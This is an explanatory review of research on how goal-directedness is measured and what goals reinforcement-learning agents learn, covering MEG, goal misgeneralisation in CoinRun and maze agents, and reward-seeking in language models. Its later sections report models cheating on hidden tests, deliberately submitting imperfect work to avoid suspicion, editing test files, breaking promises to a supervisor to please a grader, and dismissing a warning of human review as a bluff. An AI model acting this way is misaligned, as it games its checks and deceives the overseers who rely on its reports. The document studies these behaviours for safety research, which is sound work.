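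In the first experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but took random actions with a set probability. As this probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and then to 0.008. For an unknown utility, represented with a small neural network, MEG fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to 0.09. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably arises because MEG models agents as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent acted at random just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

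In the second experiment, the agent was optimal, but its goal became easier. As the goal grew from one square to four, MEG for the true reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. It mostly fell, because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. MEG with an unknown utility stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. With one goal square, the score for the unknown utility was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward, although a search over all utilities should do at least as well. The search may miss the best utility, so it gives only a lower bound.

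### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal only with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues compare it with a mechanical explanation. They call a system an agent if we describe it by a goal it pursues, and a device if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the average probability of the behaviour over all the agents they consider, and $M_d$ is the average over all the devices.

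In one example, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Each possible agent has the goal of reaching one balloon and sometimes makes mistakes. The devices choose each move based on the last move and whatever is in the square ahead, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, it was almost certainly a device. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a device was very unlikely to get there by luck. After 100 random moves, it had a 92% probability of being a device, although neither description predicted its moves well.

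In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back to another. The triangle looked like a device if agents could have only one goal, but like an agent if they could occasionally change goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on which agents and devices we include. They call it a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's knowledge and biases.

### Would the system adapt?

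Both measures can wrongly rate a system as goal-directed when its behaviour suits a goal by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to notice, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.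 It will also go left if we keep the cheese mostly on the right but change the ice so that the mouse usually slips.

The same kind of experiment can distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. Suppose we make the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm that identifies a system's decisions and the outcomes it values. They prove that the algorithm is correct under several assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change, which few real agents do.

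A thermostat fails the test because, if we replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most reinforcement learning systems. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the trained policy usually doesn't, because it no longer learns.

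MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on which variables we label as the mechanisms of the environment. They admit that MEG has a related weakness, because it covers only the situations the system actually meets. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the maze. They suggest measuring MEG while changing the environment, which would combine the strengths of both methods.

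### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a system's reward from its behaviour. Some ambiguity is harmless, such as whether the cheese is worth 1 or 2. Watching an optimal mouse in one maze also leaves many different rewards possible, but we can narrow them down by watching it in other mazes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a more serious problem that arises when the mouse may not be optimal.

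Suppose a mouse takes a crumb one step away and ignores the cheese two steps away. It may plan well and prefer crumbs, or it may prefer cheese but look only one step ahead. Putting both foods one step away could distinguish these two explanations, but others would remain. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. We observe only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The following pairs of planner and reward all explain a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

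| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Chooses the best plan | 1 for cheese |
| Chooses the worst plan | −1 for cheese |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the mouse does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the mouse does in each state, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and follows the mouse's policy | 0 everywhere |

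More observations won't help, because each pair can match everything the mouse would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't work either, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three pairs are just the policy with a few extra lines of code. Reversing both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a mouse that loves cheese from one that hates cheese and plans as badly as possible.

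They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones because, for a human, it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed the prices people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument about complexity is a conjecture, but the problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on it.

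We therefore have to assume something about how the agent plans, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. In MEG, the assumption is that an agent makes a mistake less often the more utility it would lose by it. MEG still gives the same score to a utility and its negative, which is why the mouse that always avoids the cheese scored 0.69. The sign of $\beta$ shows whether the mouse gets more or less cheese than chance, but we can conclude that it wants cheese only if we assume that it is trying to succeed.

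### What success at many goals implies

We can also infer what an agent knows from how well it pursues goals that we give it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an instruction. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the water, then the cheese", and alternatives joined by "or". They assume that on every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that we can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

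$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps.

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose a flap opens with some unknown probability each time the mouse pushes it. We tell the mouse to push it 100 times, but first to turn left if it bets that the flap will open at most $k$ times, or right if it bets on more. We repeat this with different values of $k$. If a competent mouse switches from right to left when $k$ reaches about 30, the flap must open about 30% of the time.

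Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can achieve only immediate outcomes, its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability, even if the policy is optimal. Such an agent needs to know which action is more likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed.

They tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The theorem covers only environments that the agent can fully observe. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

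Richens and colleagues' method derives a model of the world from an agent's policy and its goals. They compare this with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. Each requires two of the three, but observing behaviour gives us only the policy. Their theorem doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it assumes that the agent competently pursues goals we already know.

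### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of the argument uses cases in which random behaviour is as good as any other. In one, the maze has no cheese. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

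A defender of MEG can answer these cases by pointing out that a system scores 0 for anything it cannot affect. The paper replies that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This is true but harmless, because a score of 0 means that none of the behaviours is goal-directed towards it. The black hole case is slightly harder, because MEG is 0 if the utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, but can be positive if the utility also depends on the route. The defender can say that these are two different goals and that we have to specify which one we are measuring.

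The objection that goals can be more or less specific is harder to answer. A mouse heading for cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can test some of these possibilities by offering it other food, but we can't list every possible goal. The paper also considers two mice competing for one piece of cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on the other's. MEG requires a causal model without loops, and solving such a situation as a game takes time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. We could treat the second mouse's habits as part of the environment and measure only the first mouse, but the score would then apply only while those habits stayed the same.

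The paper infers that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues largely agree. They say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables and measures the evidence those variables provide, so a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong thing. But once we fix the variables, the possible utilities and the environment, every observer should calculate the same score, which is enough for comparing two systems on the same task. The paper accepts that such measures can be useful if their users state the assumptions.

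The paper also gives a reason to doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small neural networks were each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. This suggests that networks can implement the same goal in many different ways, but it provides little evidence about methods that examine a network's activity while it works.

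### Measurements on language models

A language model can receive its goal in words, so experimenters can measure how hard it tries to achieve a goal they already know. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal. Their score compares a model's average return with that of a random policy $\pi_0$ and of the best policy $\pi_c^*$ that is possible with the model's abilities $c$:

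$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

This score can differ from MEG. Suppose a mouse finds the cheese 80% of the time because its nose is wrong 20% of the time. No policy could do better with that nose, so the mouse scores $(0.8-0.5)/(0.8-0.5) = 1$. A mouse with a perfect nose and the same success rate scores $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.6$. MEG is 0.19 for both.

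Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To measure a model's abilities, they also gave it the subtask of estimating one block's height. They ran every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks, and used 10,000 simulations to predict how well the model would do if it used its abilities fully.

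Every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked similarly across tasks. GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, and this difference lowered its goal-directedness score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

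These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe current systems. The method assumes that a model understands how the subtasks fit together. The transcripts mostly support this, although in three of the four main tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A model with a low score may be pursuing other goals as well, so the score doesn't show that it lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to give short answers, which would discourage repeated measurements.

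*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model seems to believe as well as what it does. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to find its way to a goal square in grids of different sizes and wall densities, with 100 runs for each combination. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% without obstacles to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as favouring one direction.

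A wrong move doesn't necessarily mean the model had stopped pursuing the goal, because it may have been mistaken about the grid. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. On average across conditions, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been optimal if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. Some of these matches may be luck, because two of the four directions are often optimal in an open grid, so many wrong moves would be optimal even on an inaccurate reconstruction. The share was 88.4% in the grids with the fewest obstacles and 37.4% in mazes, where fewer moves are optimal. The results also don't establish that the model uses the information in the reconstruction to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity in a single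 layer, at the positions they had used to reconstruct the grid, its choices didn't change.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model could complete a subtask that was useful only for reaching the goal. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

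## Checking which goal an agent learned from its reward

Any agent that learns from reward can acquire a habit like picking up useless keys. If several features of a situation always occur with high reward in training, the agent may learn to pursue any of them.

### How reward changes a policy

Policy-gradient methods train a policy by adjusting its parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, the adjustment after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

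$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Moving the parameters $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The return $G$ that followed the action and the learning rate $\alpha$ scale how far the parameters move.

Suppose the mouse's policy has one parameter, and the mouse turns right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, this probability is 0.5. The mouse turns right, finds the cheese and gets a return of 0.9. The gradient here is 1 minus the probability of turning right, or 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, $\theta$ rises to $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and the probability of turning right rises from 0.5 to 0.61. If the mouse had turned left and found nothing, the return of 0 would have left $\theta$ unchanged.

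The reward appears in the formula for updating the policy, but not in the policy itself. If we switched the reward off after training, the mouse would still turn right. The update formula doesn't require the policy to contain any representation of reward.

With the same formula, the mouse can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. Suppose the policy has two inputs, the direction of the cheese and the direction of the top right corner, each with its own weight. The corner is easier to see, so its input is 2 when it is to the right, compared with 1 for the cheese. In training, the cheese is always in the corner. After one rewarded right turn, the weights are 0.45 for the cheese and 0.9 for the corner. If we now move the cheese to the left, the total in favour of turning right is $-0.45 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.35$, and the mouse heads for the empty corner 79% of the time.

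### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we should think of reward as something that shapes an agent, not as what the agent wants. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If eating pizza is the task and pleasure is the reward, a person meets this definition if they would take the pleasure without the pizza and turn down pizza that gave no pleasure. Getting a lot of reward isn't enough to meet the definition, since every competent agent does that.

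According to Turner, an update strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. When you eat pizza with friends, you have mostly been thinking about your friends, the way to the shop and the slice in front of you, so the reward strengthens those thoughts. It would strengthen the thought "this will be rewarding" only if you had been thinking it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting away rubbish. The robot may eventually understand that the button produces its reward, but its training has strengthened computations about rubbish and has not made it want to press the button. A robot that cares about tidying might avoid the button, since pressing it would make the robot care less about tidying.

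Training selects agents that get high reward, but this doesn't guarantee that they want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people mostly want things like food and friendship. Selection for reward also favours agents that pursue anything that goes with reward. If the only red object in a maze is the goal, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks the goal or one that seeks reward. This doesn't make reward optimisers unlikely, because seeking reward also leads to high reward. Which of these an agent learns to pursue depends on what it already represents and what is easiest to learn.

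Another objection rests on theorems showing that some learning algorithms always find the policy with the most reward. These theorems assume that the agent tries everything often enough, but a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that if the theorems applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used and more stable relative of REINFORCE. Model-free methods learn what to do without a learned model of the environment to plan with. The essay concedes that an agent that already makes decisions by thinking about reward could become a reward optimiser, because updates would strengthen that thinking. It also acknowledges that Turner had not analysed what happens when reinforcement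 learning starts from a pretrained language model.

### Agents that plan with learned values

A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and chooses a plan that it expects to turn out well, so it has an aim by construction. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that this aim is generally not the reward signal. The agent can't use the real reward function to evaluate a plan it is only considering, so it has to use a learned value function, which is defined over the concepts in its own model of the world. If it values a plan at 10 and the result is a reward of −5, learning lowers the value of whatever seems to have caused the bad result, which may not be the actual cause.

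Byrnes thinks that whether such an agent comes to value the signal itself depends partly on what it learns first. Suppose the mouse already knows that cheese brings a reward of 1, and later discovers that a certain signal in its brain accompanies every piece of cheese. By then it expects the reward, so there is no prediction error to raise the value it places on the signal. If it had known about the signal before it knew about cheese, it might have come to value the signal. Byrnes therefore expects at most a weak drive for reward, which competes with other desires without displacing them. Such a mouse might press a reward button when it had nothing better to do, but it wouldn't reliably give up cheese for the button.

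This argument depends on the agent having to estimate its reward. A chess program can compute from the rules whether a line of play ends in a win, so for any line it searches to the end, it plans with the real reward.

If an agent never stops learning, we may still need reward to explain what it does, even if it doesn't aim at reward. Suppose the mouse can get a reward of 0.9 a day from a route it knows. A new tunnel has a 10% chance of leading to food worth 2 a day and otherwise leads nowhere. If the mouse explores the tunnel, it gets 0.7 less on average on the first day, but gains an average of $0.1 \times (2 - 0.9) \times 99 \approx 10.9$ over the next 99 days. To explain why the mouse should explore, we need a common measure for food today and information about food later, and reward is the natural one. Reward is then the mouse's success metric, even if its target states are only pieces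 of food. If we switch off the mouse's learning, it has no use for the information, and we can describe it by its target states alone.

### The coin and the cheese

The first experiments on this question tested what agents do when pursuing a stand-in for the reward no longer earns the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

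They call this goal misgeneralisation if the policy gets low reward in the new environment and a goal explains its behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. They test the second condition with a method from Orseau and colleagues, which estimates the probability that a policy is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device following a rule. In a small grid world, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. A policy that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of only 6.7%, because it could no longer pursue a goal competently. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition never specifies how low the reward has to be.

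Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin was placed away from the right-hand end during training. Moving it in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. The very diverse layouts of the original training levels hadn't prevented the failure, because the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them.

Another of their games, in which a mouse searches mazes for cheese, is nearly the same as our running example. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it was later placed elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes with the cheese in a random place, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. Putting a few coins in completely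 different places during training helped more than putting many pieces of cheese near the usual place.

Features other than position can also stand in for the intended goal. In another version of the maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. We can't call this a mistake without knowing whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training reward was the same either way.

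An agent can also come to pursue a means as if it were the goal. In a game where keys open chests and only chests earn reward, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward.

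Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of each state. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic's estimates would have given the wrong answer.

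### What later work added

A raw success rate can hide goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only 3.63 percentage points more than the 55.50% for a baseline that just moved right, with random jumps. With so many levels, chance can't explain the difference. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent was better at surviving on its way right, and so ran into more coins. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it, which supports this explanation.

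They also built an agent that looked at unrewarded test levels and formed two hypotheses about what its reward had been for. After a person chose between two pictures, one for each hypothesis, the agent trained on the reward it had inferred and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both rewards, without the person's choice, got the coin in 65.42%. The result suggests that one well-chosen question can supply much of the information missing from training, but how well the algorithm would work elsewhere is hard to judge because it is proprietary.

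The standard agent may not have represented the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure what to do. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked after reaching the far wall. They then trained a separate system to decide when to call the expert. Given the game's images, this system called for help 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never without it. Given only the agent's internal state, it called for help less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seemed to rely on ledges instead. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the policy-gradient formula, since nothing in training rewarded the agent for distinguishing the coin from the place where it always was.

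When only a few training levels place the coin away from the end, an agent that ignores the coin loses very little average reward. For example, if these make up 1% of levels and the agent fails on all of them, it still succeeds on the other 99%. To address this, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents to minimise their largest regret across levels, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. Regret is at its maximum on the levels where the agent fails, so training concentrates on them.

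The paper also shows that a failure concerns goals and not skill. On levels where the true goal and the stand-in goal differ, it scores each policy by both, although it never uses the stand-in for training. It also tests the policy on levels where the two goals agree. When the policies missed the true goal, they were still capable enough to pursue the stand-in.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when an agent proposes its own targets, a separate estimator can reduce goal misgeneralisation by rejecting bad targets before the agent acts on them. But the estimator must also generalise, because it has to judge whether the agent can reach a target in unfamiliar surroundings.

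### Language models that reason about their graders

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. An automatic grader, which may be a set of tests or another model, assigns the rewards. Unlike the mouse, these models have already been trained on text about rewards and graders. Under Turner's argument, reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward if an agent already has them, and a language model may already have them when this training starts.

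Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well without doing what the designer wanted, for instance by editing the tests that its code has to pass. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the agent scores badly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that always skips difficult tests may do so out of habit rather than because of those beliefs.

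Reward hacking is common in recent models. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. They also cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that a Claude Mythos model found the answers to a task and submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect one would look suspicious. The second case is better evidence about motives, since the model was reasoning about who might check its work.

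Such reasoning can increase during training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning done before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. It became more common on tests of both ability and alignment. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tests of this kind. In one scenario, the model reasoned about oversight increasingly often while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the trend.

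Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. In a scenario that pressured the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the last checkpoint and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether the model would underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the model in the log scenario had acquired better motives or had stopped writing its reasoning down.

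Reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that a model wants the grader's approval. Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in this part of training. A critical response, *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

A simple conflict between instruction and reward gives clearer evidence. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which the model is told to give an even number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number earns the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model. It still did so, though less often, when told that exploiting the hint would be misaligned. When told that people would review its reasoning, it sometimes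 concluded that this was a bluff. Discussing these results, one reader argued that only a model that cared about reward in the current task would cheat so openly, since a schemer would hide it. The reply was that the model's reasoning is too convoluted to tell.

We can also look for a representation of the grader inside the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that internal signs of grader awareness increased during training of a version of Mythos 5, mainly in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. When researchers suppressed the corresponding activity, the model earned less reward. It was also less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions.

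This is causal evidence that a trained model can use a representation of its grader, which the policy-gradient formula allows but doesn't require. The known effects were mostly on presentation. Suppressing the activity didn't make the model noticeably more misaligned, and grader awareness was low when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work. Making training prompts look more like real use also reduced these presentation habits, but it reduced grader awareness only modestly. Other features of the prompts must therefore contribute to the habits.

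### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Ordinary behaviour can't show whether a model is pursuing its grader's approval or its developers' aims, because a good grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues distinguish these goals by changing the model's beliefs. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. One copy's documents state that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents state the reverse. The documents never describe how AI models respond to these preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

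Each copy then gets a coding task that it can finish only with a restricted tool, and it has to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. Four possible goals predict different patterns:

| What the model is after | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing the task | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
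| Honesty | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| The leadership's wishes | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |
| The grader's approval | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |

The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time in the first condition and 9% in the second, which clearly fits the last row. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. A second scenario, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

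Højmark and colleagues ran the same kind of test on harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They measured the model's preference for the grader's style as

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers that style and the developer prefers the alternative, and $q$ is how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. The logarithms make changes near 0% or 100% comparable with changes in the middle. By this measure, the gap for broken promises grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 between the two checkpoints.

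On average over 14 coding tasks, the grader's influence increased during training, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or an invented European law. The outcomes of conflicts between those other authorities changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints were simply better at learning from documents.

They also tested two models that the research organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, both of which had learned to edit the test files. The model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. Learning to cheat on tests seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in matters unrelated to cheating.

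The o3 results call for caution because they come from one training run, without safety training, and mostly from short tasks. To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known authority. The method correctly identified the models that favoured the grader and the leadership, but in three of four tests, the model trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. A cheaper version, which stated everyone's preferences in the prompt, didn't show a consistent increase from the early checkpoint to the late one. They think this is because the late model more often recognised the prompt as a test and was less responsive to instructions. That is plausible, but they trust the results from the documents more partly because those showed the increase they expected.

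In the promise test, the late checkpoint comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, since it usually gave up the task when it believed that honesty earned the reward. This doesn't refute Turner's argument about model-free agents that start from nothing, but it means we can't extend that argument to language models without evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, because both motives produce the same choices as long as the grader matters.

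### A test procedure

The experiments suggest a procedure for finding out what a trained agent is after.

1. List the goals that would all have earned high reward in training, including reward itself.
2. Build cases in which these goals lead to different choices, and write down the prediction for each goal in advance.
3. Test the agent where the goals still agree, to check that it is competent in the new surroundings.
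4. Work out how often an agent with each goal would succeed at the others by luck.
5. Compare the agent's choices with the predictions.

A mouse is trained in mazes where smelly, rewarding cheese is always in the top right corner. Three new mazes, each with that corner empty, can distinguish four goals the mouse might have learned.

| Goal | Cheese away from the corner | Smell in one place, odourless cheese in another | Lever that gives reward, cheese that gives none |
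| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Cheese |
| Smell | Cheese | Smell | Cheese |
| Reward | Cheese | Cheese | Lever |

Suppose that in mazes of the first kind, a mouse with any of these goals makes the choice in the table 90% of the time and otherwise goes to the other place. If the mouse goes to the corner in nine out of ten such mazes and to the cheese in one, the evidence favours the corner over the cheese by a factor of $9^8$, or about 43 million. We would need the other two kinds of maze only if it had mostly gone to the cheese.

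The mouse has to know what the lever does, but if it learns this by pressing the lever, the reward will reinforce pressing. Even a mouse that had only ever wanted cheese would then start to use the lever. The mouse should learn about the lever some other way, perhaps by watching another mouse, and we should switch off its learning during the test. Højmark and colleagues' documents serve the same purpose for a language model, because they change its beliefs about what earns reward without rewarding it for acting on them.

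Language models may also recognise a test and change their behaviour because of it. Developers can also leave the relevant case out of their tests. Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models acknowledges that testing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what the company later found. Anthropic has since added a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution, so a model cannot both solve the exercise and stay within the rules.

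To tell whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, we would need a case in which the grader still gives scores but can no longer affect anything else the model cares about. The model would also have to believe this, and convincing it may be hard, since an o3 checkpoint dismissed a warning of human review as a bluff.

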